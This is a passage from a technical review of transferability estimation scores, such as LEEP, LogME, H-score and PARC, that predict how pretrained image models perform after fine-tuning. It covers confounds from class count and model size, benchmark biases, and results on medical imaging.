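The small CIFAR-100 tasks all had five classes, which removes this effect, and the correlations were lower. But these tasks also had a tenth as many images per class, so some of the drop may come from the smaller samples. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a similar test with two other ImageNet networks, tuning the training settings for each task. With five classes and 50 images per class, LEEP's correlation with accuracy after head retraining was between 0.44 and 0.68. Neither group tested many tasks with the same number of classes and all the available images, which would separate the two explanations.

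Ibrahim and colleagues also tried to correct for the number of classes by measuring accuracy relative to guessing:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1/k} = k \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

On tasks with 2 to 100 classes, the correlation with relative accuracy was −0.95 for LEEP, 0.96 for LogME, and 0.97 or 0.98 for the H-score with shrinkage, depending on the network. Ibrahim and colleagues take this as evidence for the H-score, but using relative accuracy reverses the problem instead of removing it. A model with 90% accuracy on two classes has a relative accuracy of 0.8, while one with 60% on a hundred classes has 59. Relative accuracy rises almost automatically with the number of classes, and so do LogME and the H-score.

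Dividing by 1 − 1/*k* instead would give 0.80 and 0.60 in these two cases, which is more sensible. The number of classes would still affect the result, because telling a hundred classes apart is usually harder than telling two apart.

### Counting classes as a score

Sorkhei and colleagues tested the problem directly by treating the number of classes as a score in its own right, with fewer classes counting as better. It requires no model and no images. They compared it with 23 published measures in several settings, using weighted Kendall correlations with fine-tuned accuracy:

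- *Only the number of classes changes.* They removed classes step by step from sets of birds, scenes and objects.
- *Only the type of image changes.* They used DomainNet, which has the same 345 categories as photographs, paintings, sketches, clip art, infographics and quick drawings.
- *The whole dataset changes.* They used 12 target datasets, including Pets, aircraft, textures and retinal photographs.

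The averages for some of the measures were:

| Score | Number of classes changes | Type of image changes | Whole dataset changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of classes | 0.98 | not applicable | 0.55 |
| LEEP | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| H-score | −0.71 | 0.63 | −0.43 |
| LogME | −0.24 | 0.63 | −0.47 |
| Closeness by earth mover's distance | −0.94 | 0.06 | −0.31 |

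When the tasks differed only in their number of classes, LEEP and nearest neighbours predicted accuracy no better than the number of classes alone. The H-score ranked the tasks in nearly reverse order, because its maximum rises with the number of classes.

When only the type of image changed, the H-score and LogME were among the best measures on average, and LEEP was mediocre. Each source had only five or six targets, so the correlations varied a lot between sources. LogME's ranged from 0.11 to 0.87.

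The last column is closest to the volunteer's problem, but its averages make the scores look slightly better than they are. For the ImageNet model alone, counting classes had a correlation of 0.55, and both LEEP and nearest neighbours had 0.54. The scores clearly beat counting only for the model trained on iNaturalist, where LEEP had 0.69, nearest neighbours had 0.62 and counting had 0.40. To rank the shelter's jobs, she could start with the number of categories in each, and the scores would add little to that.

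The negative numbers for the earth mover's distance mean that datasets closer to the source tended to reach lower accuracy. The distance doesn't measure how hard a task is. Across the 12 datasets, closeness had a correlation of 0.59 with the relative gain from pretraining, which is how much of the final accuracy comes from pretraining. The relative difference in nearest-neighbour scores had a correlation of 0.90 with this gain. Similarity therefore seems more useful for predicting what pretraining adds than for predicting the final accuracy.

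### Forecasts in percentage points

The volunteer may also want a forecast such as "85% on eye infections". Ning and Braza (2026), in *TLDChoiceNet*, trained a small network that takes descriptions of the target images and of a source model or its features, and predicts the accuracy after fine-tuning. They fixed one target, photographs of leaves from 22 kinds of plant, and varied the source.

The better of their two versions had a mean squared error of 0.031 on unseen sources, a typical error of about 18 percentage points. Actual accuracy differed by only about 15 points between the worst and best sources, so always guessing the middle of that range would have been more accurate. On a new target, the simpler version had a mean squared error of 0.46, a typical error of 68 points, and some forecasts were off by as much as 80 points.

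Ning and Braza also report that a measure of feature similarity explains 97% of the variation in accuracy on the leaves. That figure comes from fitting a line to one target and does not measure how accurate the line would be on another, which could have the same similarity and be far harder.

### A bound with three terms

Theory can be used to predict a model's performance without results from past runs. Mehra, Zhang and Hamm (2024), in *Understanding the Transferability of Representations via Task-Relatedness*, proved an upper bound on a model's loss on a new task, based on how well it does on a *reference task* such as ImageNet. The reference task need not be the one the model was pretrained on, which helps when a company hasn't disclosed its training data.

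The proof turns the reference task into something like the target task in three stages. To get from wolves, lions and bees to dogs and cats, it

1. changes how much each reference class counts, so that bees count for nothing;
2. maps the reference labels to target labels, wolf to dog and lion to cat;
3. stretches or rotates the features with a linear map, to bring the wolves' features near the dogs' and the lions' near the cats'.

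Each stage can leave some loss, and the limit adds up what remains:

$$\text{target loss} \;\leq\; \text{reweighted reference loss} + H(\text{new label} \mid \text{old label}) + \tau\, W$$

The middle term is the conditional entropy from NCE and OTCE, and is zero if each reference label maps to a single target label. $W$ is the earth mover's distance between the transformed features and the target features, comparing only features from the same class, such as dogs with dogs. The constant $\tau$ limits how fast the loss can change when the features change.

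Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's loss is 0.2 on wolves and 0.3 on lions, the two classes count equally, $W$ is 0.4 and $\tau$ is 0.5. The limit is 0.25 (average loss) + 0 (entropy) + 0.20 ($\tau W$) = 0.45, which means a typical probability of at least 0.64 for the correct label. If wolves map to dogs only 90% of the time, the entropy adds 0.16 and the limit rises to 0.61.

The theorem covers a new head on fixed features, not full fine-tuning. It also assumes that:

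- the reference task has at least as many classes as the target;
- the target label depends on the image only through the reference label;
- the class proportions match after the transformation;
- the head's loss really does change no faster than $\tau$ allows, which Mehra and colleagues enforce with a penalty during training.

The experiments test only part of what the theorem covers. Mehra and colleagues usually chose as many reference classes as target classes, paired them at random, and kept the reference proportions. This made the label term zero, so the program learned only the feature map. The tests therefore don't show whether pairing similar classes, such as wolves with dogs, improves the forecast.

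In one test they used MNIST, the USPS set of handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST's images of clothes as both references and targets. The actual losses ranged from 1.14 to 1.77, and the limits from 2.80 to 3.76. Across the six pairs, the limits and losses have a Pearson correlation of 0.89, so the limit helps rank the pairs by loss. But it is too high to be a useful guarantee, because giving each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 results in a loss of only 2.30, which is below every limit.

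In a test with CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text, the limits were closer to the actual losses. With MNIST as the reference, the loss on USPS was 2.02 and the limit was 2.46. After the researchers fine-tuned CLIP on MNIST, the loss fell to 1.88 and the limit to 2.03. Training on a related public task thus improved the features for a task the model had not seen, which could help an organisation whose own images are private.

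Mehra and colleagues also found small gaps and a strong relationship between the limit and the loss on standard image datasets, with ImageNet as the reference. But the target datasets ranged from 10 classes (CIFAR-10) to 100 (CIFAR-100 and the aircraft set). Loss usually rises with the number of classes, both on the target task and on a reference task with the same number of classes, so this test has the same problem as LEEP's.

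A faster version of the measure, which replaces $W$ with differences in means and covariances, takes three to four minutes to compute. Mehra and colleagues compared it with the accuracy of five ResNets after full fine-tuning on each of three targets. The average correlation was −0.82 (lower values of the measure predict higher accuracy), slightly weaker than LEEP's 0.90. Unlike LEEP, the measure can work without target labels, by using the transformed reference classifier to guess them. With guessed labels, the correlation was −0.76 on Pets but only −0.16 on aircraft, presumably because the guesses for aircraft were poor.

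### The spread of the target data

Two source tasks can be equally far from a target and still lead to different accuracies. Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, show why in a case simple enough to solve exactly. The correct answer for each image is a weighted sum of its features, the source task has weights $\theta_S$, the target has weights $\theta_T$, and there are fewer target images than features. Fine-tuning from $\theta_S$ until the training error is zero leaves this expected squared error on new images:

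$$\text{error} = \left\| \Sigma^{1/2} P_\perp (\theta_T - \theta_S) \right\|^2$$

$P_\perp$ keeps only the part of the difference in directions the training images don't cover, because fine-tuning never changes the weights in those directions. $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the target features, so an error in a weight matters more when its feature varies more.

In a simple example, two uncorrelated features have mean zero and variances of 9 and 1. The target weights are (1, 1), source A has weights (2, 1) and source B has (1, 2), so both sources are at a distance of 1 from the target. Before fine-tuning, A's error is 9 and B's is 1. Fine-tuning each model on one image with features (3, 0) corrects the first weight and leaves the second unchanged, so A's error falls to 0 and B's stays at 1. A is worse than B before fine-tuning and better after it, and the distance between the tasks can't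 predict either result because it is the same for both sources.

Shachaf and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation with 1,000 features, where the data varied five times as much in 50 directions as in the others. The source that differed from the target only in the low-variance directions was better when there were very few examples. With more examples, the source that differed only in the high-variance directions did better, and its error reached zero with well under 1,000 examples.

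They also tested their theory on pairs of MNIST tasks, such as going from "2 or 3" to "5 or 6". With 15 training images, their bound on the error explained 89% of the variation in accuracy across 20 pairs, compared with 68% for the squared distance between the weights.

The network's depth also matters. If the target weights are double the source weights, a one-layer model still makes errors when it has too few examples. In a linear network with many layers, the error approaches zero even with a single example, because training rescales all the weights together. The error in the deep network therefore depends on how much the source and target weights differ in direction, not on the distance between them.

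These results assume perfect pretraining and labels with no noise, and most concern linear models. They are still a good reason to distrust a single number for the distance between datasets. It matters whether the shelter's photographs vary in the ways the tasks differ, and how many photographs there are to correct the difference.

### Tasks that are correlated by accident

A model can do well on a new task because the new labels happen to correlate with the old ones. Mohamud and Brink (2025), in *An empirical study of task and feature correlations*, controlled this correlation by placing two digits side by side in each image. They trained a network to classify the left-hand digit, then retrained its head to classify the right-hand digit. The right-hand digit was the same as the left with probability β and was otherwise random.

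Accuracy on the right digit rose steadily with β, but some of that rise requires no useful features. At β = 0.5 the two digits match 55% of the time, so a network that recognizes only the left digit also labels the right one correctly in more than half the images.

At β = 0 the left digit does not help, and guessing would be right 10% of the time. A simple fully connected network still reached about 49% accuracy when both digits came from MNIST and about 20% when the right one came from photographs of house numbers. The network had kept some information its own task did not require, partly because its random starting weights already responded to the right side of the image. Retraining more layers raised accuracy further, and helped most when β was low.

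Mohamud and Brink then trained a ResNet-18 on 20,000 photographs of cats and dogs and used it for four other tasks, both unchanged and with a retrained head:

| New task | Training images | Accuracy with the old head | Gain from a new head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camel or bed | 1,348 | High | Smaller |
| Cattle or bed | 3,680 | High | Smaller |
| Coffee or coin | 2,296 | Slightly below guessing | Larger |
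| Coffee or bread | 3,680 | Slightly below guessing | Larger |

Dogs, camels and cattle are often outdoors, while cats and beds are usually indoors, so the old head may have been sorting images by background. The gain from a new head was larger for the unrelated tasks, where the old head left far more room for improvement. Within each kind of task, the gain was also larger for the bigger training set, but there was only one comparison per kind, so the difference could come from the classes.

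The same effect could occur at the shelter. If the shelter photographs sick animals in the treatment room, a model might identify them by the room. LEEP, the other scores and test accuracy would all be high, but accuracy would fall on sick animals photographed elsewhere.

### Limits set by the data

A model can reach different accuracies on two tasks that are equally similar to ImageNet because one has more target images. The amount of target data also affects how much the source matters. Ning and Braza saw that the benefit of a similar source was clearest when they had few leaf photographs, and they settled on 1,000 photographs as a compromise.

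Wrong labels affect both the forecast and the accuracy. In a test by Nguyen and colleagues, wrong labels cut LEEP's correlation from 0.76 to 0.35. With 250 images and a 15% error rate, the number of wrong labels varies by chance by about six either way from task to task, which adds noise to both the score and the result. Wrong labels in the test set also limit measured accuracy, so a perfect classifier scores only 95% if 5% of the test labels are wrong.

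A better source model might seem to be a way around these limits. Around 2021, many researchers expected that improving accuracy on one huge dataset would improve results on nearly every other task. Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, checked this with more than 4,800 experiments on image models of up to ten billion weights. They mostly trained a new head on up to 25 images per class. As source accuracy rose, target accuracy often levelled off well below 100%, following

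$$e_{\text{target}} = k\,(e_{\text{source}})^{\alpha} + e_{\text{IR}}$$

where $e$ is an error rate and $e_{\text{IR}}$ is the *irreducible error*, the part that would remain if the source error fell to zero. With $k$ = 0.5, $\alpha$ = 1 and $e_{\text{IR}}$ = 0.1 (invented numbers), cutting the source error from 20% to 10% lowers the target error from 20% to 15%, and no source model can get it below 10%.

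The irreducible error depends partly on the source dataset. It also fell as the number of target images per class rose, so ambiguous labels can't fully explain it. Similarity plays a part too, since accuracy levelled off early on tasks unlike the source, such as classifying tissue samples or aerial photographs. For these tasks, features from a middle layer worked at least as well as those from the last layer. But the volunteer can't predict the accuracy ceiling from a similarity score. She would have to fit the curve to many models, and Abnar and colleagues tested its reliability with samples of 500 or more.

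They also concluded that model size, the amount of source data and training time affect target accuracy almost entirely through source accuracy. In their own results, however, stronger weight decay on the head during pretraining could lower source accuracy and raise target accuracy.

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), a later study of language models, reports that accuracy on new tasks kept rising with model size after the pretraining loss had stopped improving. At least for text, then, a model can keep improving on the target task after it levels off on the source task. Abnar and colleagues fitted their curve to the models and training methods of their time, so its ceilings may not hold for newer ones.

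In the prostate-scan study, Huang and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model's features with those of the same network trained from scratch. Across the five tasks, a larger distance between the two sets of features went with a smaller improvement from pretraining. Like the feature shift in the same study, this distance can be measured only after training.

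## Predicting which of several models will reach the highest accuracy

For the breed classifier, the volunteer is choosing among four downloaded models. All four use the same photographs and the same 37 breeds, so the number of classes can't distort the correlation between a score and accuracy, but model size can. A large network is usually more accurate than a small one of the same design, whatever the photographs show, so a score may seem to predict accuracy well simply because it is higher for large networks.

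### The usual benchmark

Most researchers who propose a score test it on nearly the same eleven convolutional networks, all trained on ImageNet. They are four ResNets with 34 to 152 layers, three DenseNets with 121 to 201 layers, GoogLeNet, Inception-v3, and two networks small enough for phones, MobileNet and MNASNet. The researchers fine-tune each network on sets of everyday images, typically searching over learning rates and weight decays, and record its test accuracy. Then they calculate the weighted Kendall correlation between the scores and the accuracies.

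In *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, which the ICLR conference accepted for 2026, Singh and colleagues asked how well someone could do on this benchmark without looking at the target images. They used one fixed order for every dataset: ResNet-152, DenseNet-201, ResNet-101, DenseNet-169, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ResNet-34, GoogLeNet, Inception-v3, MobileNet, MNASNet. These are the weighted Kendall correlations with fine-tuned accuracy:

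| Ranking | Pets | Food | Textures | Aircraft | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed order | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| LogME | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| N-LEEP | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.70 | −0.51 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| H-score | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| SFDA | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.63 | −0.22 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
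| TransRate | 0.17 | −0.05 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| GBC | −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.14 | −0.12 | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

(TransRate estimates how much information the features carry about the labels. GBC fits a bell-shaped cloud to each class and measures how much the clouds overlap.)

The fixed order did better than every score on every dataset, except on CIFAR-10, where the H-score matched it. This is possible because the same networks lead on almost every dataset. ResNet-152 had the highest accuracy on eight of the ten datasets whose rankings Singh and colleagues plot.

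The weighting makes a high score easier still to get. With eleven models, the pairs that include the best one carry 40% of the total weight, and the pairs that include any of the best three carry 72%. Ranking ResNet-152 first and the rest at random will therefore score 0.40 on average wherever ResNet-152 is the best model. If the top three are in the correct order and the other eight are random, the average rises to 0.72, well above LogME's 0.57.

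The figure of 0.91 partly reflects hindsight, because Singh and colleagues present the order after examining the networks' rankings and describe it as exploiting the benchmark's bias. They say it follows model size, with the two families alternating, but it doesn't follow the number of weights, since DenseNet-201, in second place, has less than half as many as ResNet-101, in third. A fairer test would fix the order using some datasets and try it on others.

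### What happens without the large networks

Singh and colleagues also removed ResNet-152, ResNet-101, DenseNet-169 and DenseNet-201 one after another and recalculated the correlations. With seven networks left, every score's correlation was below 0.6 on every dataset except textures and Pets. For each score, removing a single network sharply lowered the correlation on at least one dataset. They conclude that no existing score works reliably when the candidates are of similar size.

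The test does not fully support that conclusion. The remaining seven models still include two ResNets, and they differ in size, from the phone networks to Inception-v3. Correlations from seven models are also very noisy. A score unrelated to accuracy would often have an ordinary Kendall coefficient of 0.3 or −0.3 by chance, and swapping the best two models lowers the weighted coefficient by 0.19, compared with 0.10 in the full set.

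Another complaint is that score gaps predict accuracy gaps poorly. On Pets, for example, a LogME gap of 0.09 could mean a difference of 0.5 accuracy points or 2.5. Singh and colleagues tested this by calculating the Pearson correlation between the differences in score and the differences in accuracy across pairs of models. The correlation was weak for nearly all the scores, and on the aircraft photographs, networks with higher N-LEEP scores tended to have lower accuracy. If every pair counts in both directions, this measure is exactly the Pearson correlation between the original scores and accuracies. It is still useful alongside weighted Kendall, which ignores the size of the gaps.

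The fixed order shows that the benchmark can't distinguish a score that depends on the target photographs from one that merely ranks large networks higher. The scores may still be useful, because one that does worse than the fixed order could still improve a choice between two networks of the same size. The order also covers only these eleven networks, so the volunteer can't use it if she has downloaded different ones.

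Singh and colleagues recommend comparing models that have different designs but similar computing budgets, on datasets where the best accuracy is well below perfect and the best model varies from one dataset to another. They also recommend reporting each correlation again with each model left out in turn. If one model is best on every dataset, they suggest asking whether a score is needed. In *Occam's model*, the same three researchers had already proposed a harder benchmark with modern networks and images from seven domains.

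### Whether scores add anything to size

In *Scalable Diverse Model Selection for Accessible Transfer Learning*, Bolya, Mittapalli and Hoffman (2021) tested this more directly. They trained four networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) on each of eight datasets, including ImageNet, two of pet images and two of bird images. Six of the datasets also served as targets. Each target had 28 candidate models, after excluding the four trained on that target. The scores were computed from at most 500 target images, while fine-tuning used the whole training set.

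The researchers compared the scores with a rule that needs no target images:

$$\text{rule} = \text{number of layers} + \log(\text{source images} + \text{target images})$$

The number of layers dominates this sum. For the shelter's 3,680 photographs, a ResNet-50 trained on 10,000 images gets 50 + 9.5 = 59.5, using natural logarithms, while a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet gets 18 + 14.1 = 32.1.

These are the average Pearson correlations with fine-tuned accuracy, depending on what differs between the candidates:

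| Method | Network and source dataset | Network only | Source dataset only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NCE | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| LEEP | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| H-score | −0.05 | −0.11 | 0.03 |
| Layers-and-images rule | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Linear head | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Three published scores did much worse than the rule of counting layers and images, but nearest neighbours and a linear head, which are older and simpler, did better than the rule. Their advantage is largest in the last column, where all the candidates have the same design. There the rule depends only on the number of images, which hardly helps, while a linear head on the frozen features still has a correlation of 0.68. This is the best evidence so far that the volunteer can use the target photographs to learn something about a model beyond what its size shows.

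Some of the failures were due to small samples. NCE, LEEP and the H-score all improved considerably with more than 500 images. AlexNet has 4,096 features, far too many for a reliable H-score from 500 images, and reducing every model's features to 32 raised the H-score's correlation from −0.05 to 0.56. LEEP probably also did poorly because the number of labels varied from ten to a thousand across the source models.

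Bolya and colleagues then combined each score with depth by rescaling the score to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and adding the network's number of layers divided by 50. Every method improved, with the linear head rising from 0.62 to 0.69 and nearest neighbours from 0.61 to 0.68. They attribute this to depth indicating how much a network can still learn during fine-tuning, which its frozen features don't show. Both combinations are well above the 0.51 of the layers-and-images rule, so size and scores each contribute to the prediction.

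Their own score, *PARC* (pairwise annotation representation comparison), is based on distances between pairs of images. The distance between two images is one minus the correlation between their feature vectors, and the distance between their labels is calculated in the same way. The score is the Spearman correlation between the two lists of distances. PARC is closely related to LFC, which Deshpande and colleagues proposed in the same year.

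For example, two cat images and two dog images make six pairs, two of which share a label. If those two pairs have the smallest feature distances, PARC is 0.83, the maximum here because the labels don't rank the other four pairs. If one same-label pair has the smallest distance and the other has the fourth-smallest, PARC falls to 0.41.

On its own, PARC had a correlation of 0.53, lower than nearest neighbours. Compressing the features to 32 dimensions and adding depth raised this to 0.70, the highest in the study. That is only 0.01 higher than a linear head with depth, and the linear head's result varied by about as much depending on which 500 images were chosen.

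Bolya and colleagues finally added one more target and 33 models from public collections, with different designs and kinds of pretraining. With compressed features and depth included, PARC, nearest neighbours and two methods that need a model already trained on the target all scored between 0.51 and 0.52. No method did well on this varied set, which is probably closer to what the volunteer has.

### A different winner in each experiment

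The best published score varies greatly from study to study. One paper found NCE better than LEEP, while two others found the opposite. In *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022) looked for the reason by varying the set of models, the target dataset and the measure of success.

They considered two kinds of choice. In one, 17 copies of a network had learned semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel) from 17 different datasets, and each dataset in turn served as the target for the other 16 copies. In the other, 19 networks trained on ImageNet were candidates for nine classification datasets, including Pets. For each target, the researchers formed every possible set of 11 out of 16 or 14 out of 19 models and applied four measures of success:

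$$17 \times \binom{16}{11} \times 4 + 9 \times \binom{19}{14} \times 4 \approx 715{,}000$$

These 715,000 experiments are far from independent, because they reuse the results of 443 fine-tuned models and any two sets of 14 networks have at least nine in common. The number reflects how thoroughly the researchers varied the comparison, not how much new evidence they collected.

Three of the four measures were correlations. The fourth was the accuracy of the score's first choice divided by the best available accuracy. If the best model reaches 90% and the score picks one that reaches 88%, the result is 0.978. The table shows how often each score did best:

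| Score | Source dataset for segmentation, all measures | Network for classification, all measures | Network for classification, first choice only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LogME | 56% | 17% | 53% |
| N-LEEP | 4% | 73% | 30% |
| H-score | 18% | 3% | 11% |
| GBC | 13% | 6% | 4% |
| LEEP | 9% | 1% | 2% |

N-LEEP was the worst score for choosing a source dataset and the best for choosing a network. LogME did best in the last column, which matters most to the volunteer if she plans to fine-tune only one model. A score can get the overall order right and still rank a slightly worse model first. These percentages don't measure how good the winning score was, since a score with a poor correlation can win if the others have poorer ones.

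Changing the target dataset altered the ranking of the scores most. Agostinelli and colleagues ranked the five scores in each experiment and measured the Kendall correlation between the rankings from pairs of experiments that differed in one respect. For segmentation, the correlation averaged 0.23 when the target changed, 0.53 when the measure changed and 0.60 when the set of models changed. For classification, the averages were 0.62, 0.69 and 0.80. A score that ranks first in a paper's tests on a few targets can therefore easily rank lower on another target.

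A separate experiment helps explain why LEEP's correlation was so much lower on CIFAR-100 tasks with five classes and few images than on tasks with 2 to 100 classes. Agostinelli and colleagues made 100 tasks from CIFAR-100 using all the images in the chosen classes. When the number of classes varied, LEEP's weighted Kendall correlation was 0.91, and simply counting the classes gave 0.90. When every task had half of the classes, LEEP's correlation fell to 0.30. Small samples can't explain that drop, because the tasks used every image in their classes. Across four datasets with the number of classes fixed, GBC had the highest average correlation, 0.54.

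### Models that learned from other datasets

If part of a score's success comes from recognising large ImageNet networks, it should do worse on networks trained on something else. Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh (2025), in *Benchmarking Transferability*, trained the usual eleven networks on four smaller datasets and compared several scores. One was ETran, which combines a measure of how familiar the target images are to the model with a measure of how well the features separate the classes. The average weighted Kendall correlations over ten or eleven targets were:

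| Networks trained on | ETran | SFDA | LogME | Weight shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 0.562 | 0.501 | 0.534 | 0.458 |
| Caltech-256 | 0.425 | 0.322 | 0.385 | 0.358 |
| Oxford Flowers | 0.326 | 0.514 | 0.395 | 0.283 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.143 | 0.292 | 0.261 | 0.327 |
| Caltech-101 | 0.245 | 0.323 | 0.214 | 0.251 |

(For SFDA and Caltech-101, the paper prints an average of 0.211, but the ten results it lists average 0.323.)

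ETran, the best score for ImageNet networks, was the worst for CIFAR-100 networks. Most of the other correlations fell too, though SFDA's didn't fall for the networks trained on flowers. The cause isn't clear. Large networks may gain less from a small source dataset, which would make size a weaker predictor of accuracy, or the small datasets may have produced networks whose accuracies were too close to rank. All the networks in a set were trained on the same data, so unlike Bolya and colleagues' tests, these results don't show how well a score would compare an ImageNet model with a Caltech model.

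The "weight shift" column is Kazemi and colleagues' own method, which needs no target labels. It has the model label the target images with its original categories, fine-tunes it on those labels for two epochs, and measures how far the distribution of its weights has moved. It ranks models with smaller shifts higher. One weakness is that a distribution doesn't record which weight has which value, so if two weights swap values, the model changes but the measured distance is zero.

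Kazemi and colleagues describe their method as the best for networks trained on CIFAR-100 and on Caltech-101. With SFDA's corrected average, it is the best only for those trained on CIFAR-100. For head retraining, they also report a 3.5% improvement over the next best score, a correlation of 0.387 compared with 0.374. The correlations for any one method vary far more than that across targets.

All the methods did worse when the candidates were small networks, although the weight shift was steadier than the others. This agrees with what Singh and colleagues found when they removed the large networks from the candidates.

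### Current models

The eleven networks in the usual benchmark date from before 2020, and the volunteer is more likely to download a vision transformer. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) has the widest recent comparison, covering 170 pretrained vision models from 36 families on six datasets, including Pets. It reports that DINOv2, a family of transformers pretrained without labels, transfers strongly and has an unusual arrangement of features.

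Raju measures "transfer performance" by the LogME score itself, as a stand-in for how well a linear head would do, and doesn't compare the score with fine-tuned accuracy. The study's results for 170 models therefore can't show whether LogME picks the right model among current ones.

They do show how LogME would rank some models the volunteer might consider. These are the ranks of two families among the 36, with each family's score averaged over its sizes:

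| Dataset | DINOv2 | DINOv3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 9 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1 | 9 |
| Textures | 13 | 15 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 6 | 4 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 12 | 33 |

LogME ranks the newer DINOv3 near the bottom on Pets, a dataset of cats and dogs. Fine-tuning both DINOv2 and DINOv3 on Pets would show whether DINOv3 does perform badly there or whether following LogME would mean discarding a good model. The average scores also mix model sizes, and DINOv2 includes a giant version that DINOv3 lacks in this comparison. When only the large versions are compared, the gap between the two families' average scores over the six datasets shrinks from 0.31 to 0.17.

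Raju's own measure, *geometric stability*, tests whether two random halves of a model's features give the same pattern of distances between images. It isn't a substitute for a transferability score. Among the 35 families other than DINOv2, its rank correlation with LogME was only 0.21, which could be due to chance. It is more useful for checking whether it matters which features are discarded.

### Surgical video

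Everyday photographs resemble ImageNet, so even a mediocre choice of model usually works on them. In surgery the choice matters more, and labels are expensive because experts have to watch the videos. The 2025 study of surgical phase recognition tested up to 15 models on naming the stage of an operation from video frames. Some were pretrained on ImageNet or everyday video, others on endoscopic or surgical images. The videos showed surgeons removing the oesophagus (the RAMIE dataset, 13 stages) or the womb (AutoLaparo, seven stages).

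LogME performed very well at first, with a weighted Kendall correlation of about 0.83 on both datasets. The H-score's correlation was weak, and its sign depended on how the researchers combined scores from different parts of the data. TransRate's correlation was about −0.2, so it tended to rank better models lower.

*Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* then removed models from the comparison. On RAMIE, LogME's correlation dropped to 0.24 without the three best models, and to −0.07 without the three best and three worst. On AutoLaparo, removing the best model reduced the correlation to 0.36.

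Part of this drop follows from the weighting. With 15 models, the pairs that include one of the best three carry 65% of the weight, so a score that ranks those three correctly and orders the other twelve at random will average 0.65. The correlations after the removals are hard to distinguish from chance, since randomly ordering 12 or 9 models can produce a correlation of 0.2 or more.

LogME was still useful on RAMIE. If the volunteer worked in a hospital and had these 15 models, the score would help her find the strong ones. It would help her little in choosing between models within about five to seven percentage points of each other, where the researchers say it stops working. Her four downloads could easily be that close, since she has presumably left out any obviously weak models.

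### Scans in three dimensions

*Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 candidate models, including two with random starting weights, on 14 tasks with MRI and CT scans. Nine tasks were segmentation, such as outlining a tumour or an artery. The other five required one prediction for the whole scan, such as the patient's age.

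Their results have the variety that Singh and colleagues asked for. Seven different models came first on the nine segmentation tasks. One convolutional network was best at outlining multiple sclerosis lesions but only 21st at outlining arteries in the brain. Pretraining didn't always help. A randomly initialised network came second at estimating age from brain scans, ahead of all seven networks of the same design pretrained on the full collection.

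To judge a segmentation, researchers compare the region the model marks with the region an expert marks. The *Dice score* is twice the size of the overlap divided by the combined size of both regions:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

If the expert marks 100 voxels (three-dimensional pixels), the model marks 80, and both mark 72 of the same voxels, the Dice score is (2 × 72)/(100 + 80) = 0.80, or 80 points. A perfect match scores 100 and regions with no overlap score 0. Voxel accuracy would be misleading, because a model that marks nothing still labels nearly every voxel correctly in a scan with a small tumour.

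Tang and colleagues measured regret for a shortlist of three models, assuming that a hospital would fine-tune all three and keep the best. The regret is the best Dice score among all 23 candidates minus the best among the three. If the best candidate overall reaches 80.0 and the three on the shortlist reach 78.8, 77.0 and 74.0, the regret is 1.2 points.

They compared the scores on four segmentation tasks. Regret is in Dice points:

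| Method | Kendall correlation | Regret, first choice | Regret, shortlist of three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CC-FV | 0.447 | 2.165 | 1.253 |
| GBC | −0.188 | 3.745 | 1.121 |
| LogME | −0.107 | 4.997 | 1.526 |
| H-score | −0.097 | 4.997 | 1.526 |
| Fixed order from other tasks | 0.490 | 3.574 | 1.126 |
| InsightRank | 0.433 | 0.443 | 0.160 |
| InsightRank's statistics, same rule for every pair | 0.480 | 1.808 | 1.227 |
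| Random choice | 0 on average | not reported | 1.753 |

CC-FV, a score designed for segmentation, is higher for models whose features are consistent for the same tissue in different patients and varied overall. Despite a correlation of 0.447, its shortlist of three never contained the best model and lost 1.25 points on average, only half a point less than choosing three at random. GBC's correlation was slightly negative, but its shortlist regret was lower than CC-FV's because its top three included the best model on two of the four tasks.

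The fixed order does not rely on hindsight, because Tang and colleagues ranked the models by their average results on five other segmentation tasks and applied that order unchanged to these four. This order had the highest Kendall correlation in the table, even though no single model dominates this benchmark, and its shortlist was slightly better than CC-FV's. The hospital gains from computing a score only if the score does better than such an order.

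InsightRank, Tang and colleagues' own method, did so on shortlist regret. It compares models two at a time, with a statistic that depends on their designs. Between two convolutional networks, the winner is the one with more voxels whose features are closest to the average of their own class. Between two transformers, the winner is the one with smaller feature values. Between a convolutional network and a transformer, the winner is the one that separates the classes by a *smaller* margin. The ranking depends on how many comparisons each model wins.

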